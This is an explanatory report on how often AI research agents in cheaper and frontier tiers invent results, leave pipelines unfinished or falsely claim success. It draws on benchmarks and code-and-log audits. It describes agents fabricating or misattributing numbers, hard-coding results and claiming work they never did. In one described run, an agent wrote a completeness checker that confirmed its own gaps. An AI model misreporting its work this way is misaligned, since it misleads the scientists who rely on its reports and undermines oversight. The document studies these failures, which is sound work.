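# Invented results and unfinished work in AI research agents: how cheaper and frontier models differ

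## Model tiers, research agents and what counts as an invented result

An AI research agent is a language model running inside software that lets it read data, write and run code, check the output, and repeat until it delivers a report. Scientists now give such agents tasks that take hours. For example, *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gives general-purpose coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex eight hours to run a campaign of experiments in biology, chemistry or materials science. The agent orders batches of measurements from a lab service (which mostly replays data from published studies), uses the results to choose the next batch, and then delivers a model that ranks designs the agent has never measured. Wen and Liu estimate that a human expert would need 8 to 12 hours.

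AI research agents can fail in ways that a reader of the final report may not notice. Some runs end before the agent has completed every required step, and others end with a report containing numbers that no computation produced. Model prices differ by a factor of eighty, so anyone with many research tasks has a strong reason to pick a cheap model, and then to ask whether it invents more results than an expensive one. The answer depends a good deal on the definitions of "cheap" and "invented".

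### An agent at work

Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes a drug switches on or off. Two laboratories have each treated some cell samples with the drug and left others alone. Each has saved a file that counts, sample by sample, the RNA copies of every gene, which is a measure of how active the gene is. The biologist asks an agent for a five-step analysis:

1. Check the samples in the first laboratory's file and drop those with too little RNA to trust.
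2. Normalise the counts, so that a sample the machine read more deeply does not look more active in every gene.
3. Test each gene for a difference between treated and untreated samples, with a correction for testing thousands of genes at once.
4. Do the same three things with the second laboratory's file.
5. Report how many of the genes from step 3 also differ in the second laboratory's samples.

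These steps are the task's pipeline, the ordered work that leads from raw data to reported result.

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The harness is the software that carries out such actions for it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the execution system around the model, which controls what information reaches the model, which tools the model may call and when a run may stop. In the biologist's case, the harness first sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a request to open the first file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to a running history, and sends the history back to the model. The model then writes a script for step 1, the harness runs it and returns an error message, and the model writes a corrected script. This exchange may continue for hundreds of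 rounds.

In the harness behind *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the model outputs either a tool call or a final delivery each round, and the loop continues until the final delivery. When the history grows past a set length, the harness compresses it, so in later rounds the model works from a shortened version of earlier results.

So the model usually ends its own run by writing a report instead of another command, and nothing in the bare loop checks that step 4 happened. A harness can add such a check. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes control mechanisms (limits, verification and fixed actions) in its definition of a harness, alongside the loop, the tools and the management of the history. But a harness that allows only fifty tool calls may end the run at step 3, whatever the model would have done next.

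Changing the harness can change an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) argues for coding agents. A failure rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and attributing it to the model requires comparing models in the same harness.

### What "cheaper" can mean

Most makers sell a range of models, and a model's tier is its place in that range by capability and price, with flagship models at the top, mid-price models in the middle and small models at the bottom. Makers charge per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and they charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text the harness sends. The table gives list prices in late 2026, input first, from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and, for the two cheaper OpenAI models, an OpenAI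 rate card.

| Tier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |
| Mid-price | Claude Opus 5.5: $4 / $20; Claude Sonnet 5.5: $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10; GPT-6.1 Terra: $1 / $5 |
| Small | Claude Haiku 5.5: from $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |

Google's range is harder to sort into tiers. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at $4 and $20 each from 1 December 2026, Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 and $7.50, and an older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at $0.30 and $2.50.

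At list price, ignoring discounts for repeated input, an analysis in which the harness sends two million tokens in total and the model writes 100,000 costs $20 on Fable 5.2, $5 on Sonnet 5.5 and 25 cents on Haiku 5.5. The Haiku bill could rise to as much as $1.25, because Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists a rate five times higher once a single prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and a long analysis can accumulate that much history. Models also use different numbers of tokens on the same task, so the price per token is only a rough guide to the price per result.

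People who call a model "cheaper" may be referring to its size, price, age or licence, and a model that meets one of these criteria fails another more often than one might expect.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The Anthropic and OpenAI price pages don't give parameter counts, so calling Haiku or Luna "small" is an inference from price and speed. Published counts predict price poorly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and costs $2 and $10. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that this is the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. The count is also ambiguous, because a model may use only some of its parameters for each token. The model card for its predecessor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters in total but only 104 billion,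 about 4%, active for any one token.

A model's size does not determine its ability either. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. It kept the parameter count, did not repeat the initial training, and put far more computing into the later stages. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) reports that the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of capability tests, rose 11 points as a result, from about 44 to about 55, while the price fell by about a third.

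A model's price is a commercial decision and can change overnight. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its then-new model, by roughly 80%, to 20 cents and $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Anyone who ran Luna on 29 July and again on 31 July ran the same model at two very different prices, so the price cut would not explain any change in its rate of invented results.

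Older models can cost more than newer, better ones. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75, nearly four times the price of Opus 5.5. A new mid-price model can also outperform a recent flagship. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists scores on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 of 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 32.4% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much. "Flagship" and "small" are therefore meaningful only relative to a date, and a flagship in a study from 2025 may well be weaker than a mid-price model on sale now.

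A model has open weights if its maker has published the parameters for anyone to download and run, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* explains. Users can reach a closed model only through services that its maker authorises. The best open models are neither tiny nor far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in early November. When the model launched two weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis scored it above GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

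### One missing file, six endings

Back to the biologist. Step 3 has found 212 genes that respond to the drug. The agent then looks for the second laboratory's file, and it is not there, because someone forgot to upload it. Steps 4 and 5 are now impossible. The run can still end in several ways:

- An honest stop. The agent delivers the 212 genes, states that the second file is missing, and states that it could not do steps 4 and 5.
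- An incomplete pipeline, without notice. The report presents the 212 genes and ends there. Every number in it is real, and a reader who has forgotten the instructions may not miss the rest.
- A disclosed substitute. The agent splits the first laboratory's samples into two halves and finds that 140 of the genes differ in both. The report labels this a split-sample check and explains that the second file was missing.
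- A misattributed number. The agent runs the same split and gets the same 140, but the report gives it as the number of genes that replicated in the second laboratory.
- A fabrication. The report gives 171 as the number that replicated. No script in the run produced 171.
- A false success. The agent declares all five steps complete, although a simple test for output from the second file would fail.

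These endings overlap because the terms describe different parts of a run. "Incomplete pipeline" applies to the work whenever a required step remains undone, whether or not the agent admits it, so strictly it covers every ending on the list, including the honest stop. "False success" describes the closing declaration, and it can accompany a fabricated number, a misattributed one or no number at all. A test that only counts finished steps cannot show which agents invent results, because it gives the honest stop and the fabrication the same zero for step 4.

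*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misattribution from fabrication. A fabricated number never came out of the agent's work, while a misattributed number did, but from a different experiment, metric or run. Both mislead the biologist equally, but they take different checks to catch. A search of the agent's files for 171 finds nothing, which is a warning. A search for 140 finds a match, so the biologist would have to trace the number back to its script to learn that the second laboratory's data never went into it.

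Simulated data are harder to classify. The agent might generate random counts, save them under the missing file's name and run the whole analysis on them. The reported number then comes from a real computation, but it is still a fabrication if the report presents it as a finding about the second laboratory's samples, because it isn't based on any observation of them. If the report states plainly that the data are simulated, the number is a disclosed but nearly worthless substitute.

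Fabrication here means presenting a result as computed or observed when no such computation or observation produced it. The definition concerns only the report and the record of the run, and leaves open whether there was anything like an intention to deceive. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, uses the word more broadly for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, which would include the 140 as well. Several of these endings could result from completion bias, the tendency to deliver something in the requested form even when the honest answer is that the task cannot be done.

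### Two ways to count

To count fabrications, researchers have to compare reports with logs. This is slow, so many give part of the job to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work. The results can be expressed as a per-run rate, which divides failures by all runs, or a per-claim rate, which divides them by only the runs, or the individual statements, in which the agent claimed something.

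Suppose the missing file turns up, and the biologist gives each of two models the full task 100 times. The figures are invented for illustration. Model A usually finishes, but Model B usually crashes or runs out of time before it reports any replication count.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that report a replication count | 80 | 10 |
| Runs in which that count is a fabrication | 8 | 5 |
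| Per-run rate | 8% | 5% |
| Per-claim rate | 10% | 50% |

The per-run rate equals the share of runs that make a claim multiplied by the per-claim rate. That is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 for Model A and 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for Model B. Model B looks more honest per run, even though its per-claim rate is five times as high, because it rarely finishes and so has few chances to invent a final result.

The per-claim rate is the relevant one for someone reading a finished report, because that reader never sees the runs that produced nothing. But it is less certain when a model seldom finishes. Five failures in ten claims are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, at 95% confidence. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the ten runs that Model B finished may also have been on easier tasks than Model A's eighty, which would make the comparison unfair.

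The failure rate also depends on whether researchers count runs or statements. If two of the forty numbers in a report are fabricated, the failure rate is 5% by statement, but the whole run counts as failed. Two researchers could therefore grade the same reports identically and publish rates that differ tenfold.

### The question

Are invented results concentrated in cheaper models, and if so, is the cause their price, their ability, their training or the software around them?

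Price is the least likely to affect invention directly, since nothing inside a run depends on what the tokens cost, though people may give a cheap model fewer retries and check its work less. Ability is a more likely cause, because a weaker model gets stuck more often and each time could invent a result. Training could matter separately, because two models that get stuck equally often may differ in how readily they stop and report it. A harness that requires a number in a fixed format, or has no way to report failure, could make any model more likely to invent a result. Comparing a flagship with a small model changes several of these factors at once, so separating their effects requires narrower comparisons, such as one model in two harnesses, or two models of similar ability from makers who train them differently.

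## Benchmarks that score how much of a scientific task gets finished

The most direct way to compare an expensive agent with a cheap one is to give both the same task and score what they hand in. Several groups did this for scientific work in 2026. The most capable models finish considerably more of the work, but among the rest, price is a poor predictor of how much gets finished. Readers can also learn little about invented results from these scores.

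### Autonomous Science Bench

In *Autonomous Science Bench*, Wen and Liu gave each of ten models three attempts at each of six campaigns. Only 51 of the 180 trials passed.

A trial passes if it clears two tests, which Wen and Liu call gates. The discovery gate tests the agent's choice of experiments. In the biosensor campaign, for example, the agent starts with a protein that responds strongly to zinc and weakly to lead, and looks for variants that do the reverse. It can order measurements of 30 variants from a catalogue of 677, in three rounds of ten. At least 21 of the 30 must be selective for lead, compared with about three if the variants were picked at random.

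The learning gate tests the predictive model that the agent delivers afterwards, which ranks 332 variants that the agent could not measure. Each good variant in the top 20 gets credit equal to its value divided by log₂(position + 1), so it counts in full at first place, half at third and a third at seventh. The score is the total credit divided by the total for a perfect ranking, and the agent needs 0.70 to pass.

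The table sorts each model's 18 trials by the gates they missed, with the total model cost.

| Model | Passed | Missed discovery only | Missed learning only | Missed both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $190 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | $173 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | $52 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 7 | 2 | 2 | 7 | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | $7 |
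| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | $8 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (open) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | $26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B (open) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 (open) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 17 | $8 |

Astra passed 72% of its trials, Opus 67%, Terra 44% and Luna 28%. The strongest and weakest models differ most in how often they missed both gates. Astra and Opus each missed both once, while Haiku missed both in 17 of its 18 trials.

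Cheaper models don't all tend to miss the same gate. Sonnet cleared the learning gate in 11 trials and the discovery gate in 5, while Luna cleared discovery in 11 and learning in 6. In the nuclease campaign, a search for more active versions of an enzyme, one Sonnet run found 195 good variants, above the required 190. It still failed because most were near-copies of one another, and together they covered 142 distinct families when the gate required 175.

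Wen and Liu also examined how agents used their measurements. In the biosensor trials that passed, about 70% of the first ten orders were hits. The failing trials reached that rate only in the last round, too late to collect 21 hits from 30 orders. In the campaign to find copper alloys that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, passing and failing trials found hits at similar rates, and 19 of the 24 failures were due only to the delivered model.

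Astra's bill was 28 times Luna's, and its pass rate was 2.6 times as high. Luna cost $1.38 per passed trial and Astra $14.63, although a buyer who can't tell a pass from a failure would also have to pay for checking. In the biosensor campaign, Luna, the cheaper model, did better than Opus. It passed two of its three runs for a total of 77 cents. All three Opus runs failed, with 16, 19 and 17 selective variants, and together cost $30.

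I would not read much into the order of the lower half. With only eighteen trials, Luna's five passes are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 53%, and Sonnet's two with a rate from 1% to 35%. The models also ran under different conditions. Luna, Terra, Astra and Opus used their maximum reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model works through a problem before acting), Sonnet used a lower setting, and Haiku used its default. Sonnet finished its three biosensor trials in a total of five minutes, while Luna took forty. Each maker's models ran in that maker's own harness, and the open-weight models ran in a minimal one. Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, so its zero reflects its age as well as its size.

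In all 180 trials, the agents completed every round and delivered a model in a valid format, including those running Haiku. The harness probably helped, because the lab service rejects a batch of the wrong size or a round out of order without counting it against the agent, which can then try again. Inventing a measurement couldn't help an agent either, because the grader reads the lab's own record and runs the delivered model itself. This makes the pass rates trustworthy, but it also means nobody scored what the agents wrote about their work.

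### Cost, model size and reasoning effort

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gives agents more freedom and grades their written reports. In each of its 52 tasks, an agent receives the notebooks, data and interim conclusions that a real laboratory had at some point in its work. The agent requests experiments in ordinary language, and a second agent, which has the laboratory's full records, replies with the recorded reading or one calculated from those records. Each request uses part of a budget. The first agent then writes a report, and an LLM judge compares it with what the laboratory later found. A report scores zero for the whole task unless it earns full credit on every core point.

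Wan and Zhu tested 13 models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, making 17 configurations. The table shows some of them, with their scores out of 100 and the cost of running all 52 tasks.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 45.0 | $424 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 40.2 | $141 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 31.7 | $46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 30.9 | $93 |
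| GPT-6 Astra, high | 30.7 | $309 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 28.7 | $60 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 26.1 | $23 |
| DeepSeek-flash, high | 20.0 | $12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, high | 18.1 | $83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 16.5 | $29 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 10.6 | $3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 5.4 | $2 |

Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of cost, and a straight line fitted to all 17 configurations gains about 13 points for every tenfold increase in cost. The line accounts for only a little over half of the variation in scores, so there are substantial exceptions. Sol matched Astra at about a seventh of the cost, and DeepSeek-flash, which cost $12, did at least as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cost $83.

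The clearest evidence here comes from running the same model at two effort levels. More effort raised Sonnet's score from 16.5 to 28.7, Opus's from 30.9 to 40.2, Sol's from 26.1 to 31.7 and Luna's from 5.4 to 10.6. Opus at medium effort scored only about two points higher than Sonnet at high effort. Comparing a flagship at high effort with a small model at its default effort will therefore overstate the gap between tiers.

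Small differences in the table mean little, because DeepSeek-flash's average ranged from 15.9 to 21.9 when Wan and Zhu ran it three times on the full set. DeepSeek-flash also judged every model, including itself, but this seems to have done little to distort the scores. Opus 5.5 rejudged 20 of DeepSeek-flash's own runs and reached the same verdict on 19.

Of 21 failed Opus runs on tasks that charged for experiments, 13 had more than 10% of their budget left. Wan and Zhu reran the other eight with twice the budget, and two passed. More often, the agent failed because it settled on an explanation too soon. In one task, an assay of sugar in oyster tissue reads about 30% too low. Opus, one of the two best models in the comparison, checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out. It completed the pipeline with a wrong answer because it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering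 only about 70% of the sample.

A model's release date can matter more than its tier. In August 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released a set of 70 research workflows and ran each model three times on every one. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0% at a cost of $7,000, Claude Fable 5 solved 21.4% at a cost of $14,200, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 3.3%. On the later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page, GPT-6 Astra solves 68.1% and Opus 5.5 solves 63.3%, each for about $5,000. The gap between Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, is wider than the gap between the best and worst models in August.

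### Where the runs stop

A single pass mark doesn't tell a reader how far a failed run got. Some benchmarks also measure partial progress.

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten bioinformatics tasks, such as finding the mutation behind an inherited disease, and scored the share of required steps each agent completed. It tested models from late 2025, which are now well behind the best. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the mid-price Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, completed 82.5%, and the weakest completed 65%.

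Fa and colleagues read some of the runs by hand and saw certain open-weight models repeat the same repair over and over or quit before reaching a result. The closed models more often recovered from an error and continued. This difference is consistent with cheaper models leaving more pipelines incomplete, but they report it as an impression and did not count cases.

Their test of padded instructions complicates the picture. They added text to each prompt that was on topic but unnecessary, and the agent completed 28% fewer steps on average. In three of the ten tasks its completion fell by a full 100 percentage points. It kept restating the task and then ended the run with almost nothing done, which is what the weaker open models had done with ordinary prompts. So quitting early is not peculiar to cheap models, and an untidy prompt can bring it out in an expensive one. (On one task, oddly,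 the padding raised completion by 75 points. Each task had only one padded run.)

*MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower comparison, of three Anthropic models from the same generation on the same 50 jobs. Given a phrase such as "a park bench", the agent generates a shape, decides where the bench carries people's weight and what holds it up, assigns materials, and simulates how it bends. The software pauses at six points until the agent has approved the work so far. Opus 5.5 cost $65.29 for the 50 objects, Sonnet 5.5 $26.22 and Haiku 5.5 $7.44.

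Haiku failed to complete 4 of its 50 sessions, while Opus completed all of its sessions. If the two models were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the small model stops early more often. The 46 sessions Haiku finished are stronger evidence that a current small model can get through a long pipeline. Haiku took 5 hours 39 minutes in total, slightly longer than Opus, which took 5 hours 23 minutes.

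Two panels of LLM judges then graded the engineering. The table counts the objects to which both panels gave a high grade.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Supports and loads | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Materials | 19 | 18 | 15 |

Sonnet did about as well as Opus at less than half the cost, and Haiku was somewhat worse on all three. These grades deserve limited weight because the panels' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

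Most runs in *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fall short near the end. Each of its 97 workflows requires a set of consistent outputs, such as a script, two tables, some plots and a written report. A run passes only if the whole set satisfies the grading rubric, while a separate average score gives credit for partial work. The best models averaged nearly 88 out of 100 but passed only 20 workflows, or 20.6%. In analytical chemistry, the best average was 87.6, but only one run passed across all the models.

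Two pairs of models can be compared with the maker and harness held constant. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, passed 20 workflows, and the cheaper Terra passed 15. Both passed 9 of the 23 medium-difficulty tasks, so the whole difference came from the 74 hard ones, of which Sol passed 11 and Terra 6. DeepSeek's V4 Pro passed 13 workflows and the smaller V4 Flash passed 12, but each model had one run per task, so a difference of one workflow isn't meaningful. Sol also judged the parts of the rubric that needed a judge. Apodex, which built the benchmark, entered a model of its own, which finished in the lower half.

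### What a failed run contains

In all of these benchmarks, an agent that stops and admits it can't finish fails to pass, as does one that fabricates results, but some scoring rules could reward fabrication. In *BioAgent Bench*, the LLM judge is given the final table and the names of the intermediate files, but not the contents of those files, and its instructions prioritize evidence of completion over numerical accuracy. An agent that filled a table with invented values in the right format could, in principle, get a high completion score.

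Wan and Zhu came closer to separating the different ways a run can end. They took 126 of their runs and had a language model compare the reports with the hidden answers, without seeing the scores. Forty-three reports were correct, 69 were plausible but wrong, and 6 were incomplete. The other 8 runs produced no report. So when these agents failed, they usually submitted a report that looked finished but reached the wrong conclusion.

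That is still not a count of fabrications, because an agent can run every experiment it describes and misread the results, as Opus did with the oysters. The "plausible but wrong" group also includes reports that left a main question open when the hidden answer settles it, so it mixes some candid admissions of uncertainty with confident errors. The 126 reports are not a random sample either. Wan and Zhu picked one passing and two failing runs from each task that had both, and one failing run from each of the others, so the proportions are not failure rates and cannot be used to compare tiers.

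*FrontierChallenge* gives a rough measure of how often agents falsely claim success. Ten models ran in Claude Code, and 849 of their 970 runs did not pass. In 641 of those 849 (75.5%), the final message contained words claiming completion. The figure for runs that passed was 90.1%, so a claim of completion is weak evidence that a run passed. These counts come from a word search, which would also catch an honest sentence such as "I completed the first four steps but not the fifth". A run can also miss the pass mark over a single flawed plot, in which case the agent may not have known. Claims of completion were less common (61.2%) among runs that scored below 50, which suggests that agents notice some of their larger failures. The published figures pool all ten models, so they do not show whether the cheaper ones claimed success more often.

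LLM judges also reviewed most of these runs and rated how faithfully each agent stuck to what it had observed. Claude Opus 5 scored 3.95 out of 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash 3.77, Gemini 3.7 Flash 3.45 and an older open model, Qwen3.5, 3.00. These scores include a deduction for runs that failed an integrity check, without which Qwen3.5 would score about 3.55. The stronger models scored higher, but by modest margins, and an average is a poor way to detect rare events because it would barely change if an agent invented a number in three of its 97 runs.

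Of these tests, the corrupted-file test by Fa and colleagues is the most informative about whether agents stop honestly, because stopping is often the right response. The researchers damaged an input file in each of their ten tasks and examined what the agent did next. It missed the damage in three tasks. In one of those, the researchers had scrambled the patient records so that they contradicted the instructions, and the agent analysed them anyway and reported incorrect results. It noticed the problem in the other seven tasks, but in three of them it switched to a different analysis or downloaded other data, and in a fourth it continued until a tool failed. Fa and colleagues describe only two runs in which the agent ended the analysis early because of the damage.

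A second test added irrelevant decoy files. The agent ignored them in eight of the ten tasks. In one of the other two, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included an unrelated organism in a genome comparison. The agent did compute the resulting numbers rather than invent them, but it used the wrong data.

Fa and colleagues ran each of these tests once per task. They left open-weight models out of their robustness experiments because those models finished too few of the ordinary tasks. As a result, the experiments don't show how the models most likely to get stuck behave when that happens.

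## Audits that compare finished papers with their code and logs

An audit compares an agent's report with the scripts, logs and result files in the folder it worked in. Reading the report alone does little to reveal invented results. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), an analysis of how AI authors and AI reviewers adapt to each other, cites a test on a balanced set of AI-written papers with and without hidden flaws in their methods. Auditors who saw only the paper were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 81.5% when they also had the working files.

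Several groups audited AI-written papers against their code and logs in 2026. They found unsupported results in a large share of the papers, but no consistent difference between cheap and expensive models. In the audit with the most recent models, three expensive Claude models did about as badly as three open-weight models. Three agents did well, and two of them were the newest in the comparison.

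### Fifteen open problems, 135 papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for research ideas that nobody had published. The 15 ideas cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and each follows up one of the scientist's own papers. One is to find out how much hardware noise a certain quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

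Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that listed the experiments to run, the files to deliver and the rules of conduct. One rule required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry, so the agents knew in advance what the auditors would check. They had internet access, no time limit, and as much computing power as the scientists thought the problem needed, up to eight high-end GPUs. In early trials, agents often quit without a complete submission. Lee and colleagues therefore relaunched each agent in the same folder until it judged its work complete, up to five times.

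The auditors checked three conditions. A submission has integrity if it contains no fabrication or unverifiable claim, it is complete if it has all the required files and sections, and it is sufficient if it meets the scientific bar the scientist set. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, each time reading its files and answering a list of specific questions. A criterion counted as met if it was met in at least three of the four gradings, and a submission passed a condition only if it met every criterion.

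None of the 135 papers passed all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The table shows the results by agent. The median running times are from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who later re-analysed the same papers.

| Agent | Papers passing integrity (of 15) | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met | Papers with false claims of completed work | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 1 | 1.3 |
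| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 9 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 11 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 9 | 19.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 12 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 11 | 13.9 |

The zero pass rates make the agents look worse than they are, because the judge counted about 18 integrity criteria per paper and a single miss fails the paper. An agent that met each criterion 65% of the time, independently, would pass fewer than one paper in a thousand, even if most of what it wrote was accurate. But the strict rule doesn't fully explain the gap between the top three agents and the other six. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the criteria, 13 of Astra's papers passed, as did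 9 each from Sol and Opus 5.5, while the other six agents still had none.

Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. A paper can appear in more than one of these counts. Only two papers contained hard-coded results, which are values the agent typed into its code and presented as computed.

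Even with the relaunches, only one of the 135 submissions had a complete pipeline, and it came from Astra. Most often, the agent had left out a required record, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments or a training log for each random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

### Testing the price explanation

The nine agents form three groups of three, each with 45 papers. If low price were the main cause of failure, the three open-weight agents should have failed more often than the Claude models.

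| Papers with this failure (of 45) | Astra, Sol, Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description does not match the code | 10 | 42 | 38 |
| Numbers contradict the evidence | 8 | 39 | 38 |
| False claims of completed work | 7 | 29 | 32 |
| Test data used during development | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| Misreported baselines | 0 | 3 | 12 |
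| Hard-coded results | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The older Claude models and the open-weight models had the three most common failures about equally often. The open-weight agents made false claims of completed work in 32 papers and the older Claude models in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fable 5 made such claims in 9 of its 15 papers, the same number as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet Fable 5 was expensive, costing twice as much to run as Opus 5 on the Terminal-Bench research workflows.

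The rarer failures cluster in the open-weight agents. An agent can misreport a baseline, the existing method that a new one has to beat, by giving it a wrong score or by describing a comparison that it never ran properly. Of the 15 papers with this fault, 12 came from open-weight agents (five from Kimi, four from GLM and three from DeepSeek). If the two groups were equally prone to the fault, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, though one such gap is less surprising among seven categories. Hard-coding is the failure on the list closest to plain invention, and both papers with hard-coded results also came from open-weight agents, one each from Kimi and GLM, but two cases are too few to establish a difference.

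Release date explains the differences between the agents better than price does. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, come from the same maker, sit in the same tier and ran in the same harness. Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria and made false claims in 11 papers, while Opus 5.5 met 90.4% and made false claims in 2. Opus 5.5 and Astra joined the comparison after the first seven agents had produced 105 papers. At that point, only GPT-5.6 Sol had a paper that passed.

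Sol is therefore the exception to the release-date explanation. Ability alone doesn't explain its integrity score either, because Sol and Fable 5 were fairly close on the criteria for science and deliverables (74.9% and 71.0%), but Sol met 88.7% of the integrity criteria and Fable 5 only 66.5%. Fable 5 did nearly as much of the work but described it much less accurately. Differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic train their models could explain this, but so could the harness. The OpenAI models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Anthropic's own software, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that the program that checks whether a submission is complete failed to run much more often for some Claude agents than for others.

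The audit also can't measure the effect of a model's size. None of the nine agents used a small closed model such as Haiku or Luna. The open-weight models are cheap relative to the flagships, but at least one of them, Kimi K3, is large. The open models also differ from the closed ones in maker, harness and release date.

### Weak checks and unfinished repairs

Lee and colleagues also read the logs of 64 randomly chosen runs to see how the failures happened. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a weak check of its own work as proof that it had met a broader requirement. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a poor solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier without authorisation.

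In one Fable 5 run, a weak check survived many rounds of review. The agent planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent wrote a completeness checker that took its list of expected runs from the same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never been scheduled. The agent relied on this result in its later reviews.

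In a GLM-5.3 run, the agent wrote in a project file that it had run all four reference configurations and compared them with the archived results, while the first was still running and the other three had not started. When the first one finished, its answer was far from the known value. The agent also did a good deal of real repair work in the same run, so it would be wrong to call the whole effort faked.

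An agent can also give up on a repair honestly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for a long time on a new method, found that it missed the efficiency target and did worse than the old method on all three extra materials, and wrote a paper that acknowledged these results. Lee and colleagues correctly count this as a failure to go back and try again, but in this report's terms it is closer to an honest stop than to a false success. The 34 runs in this category therefore shouldn't be read as 34 cases of misreporting.

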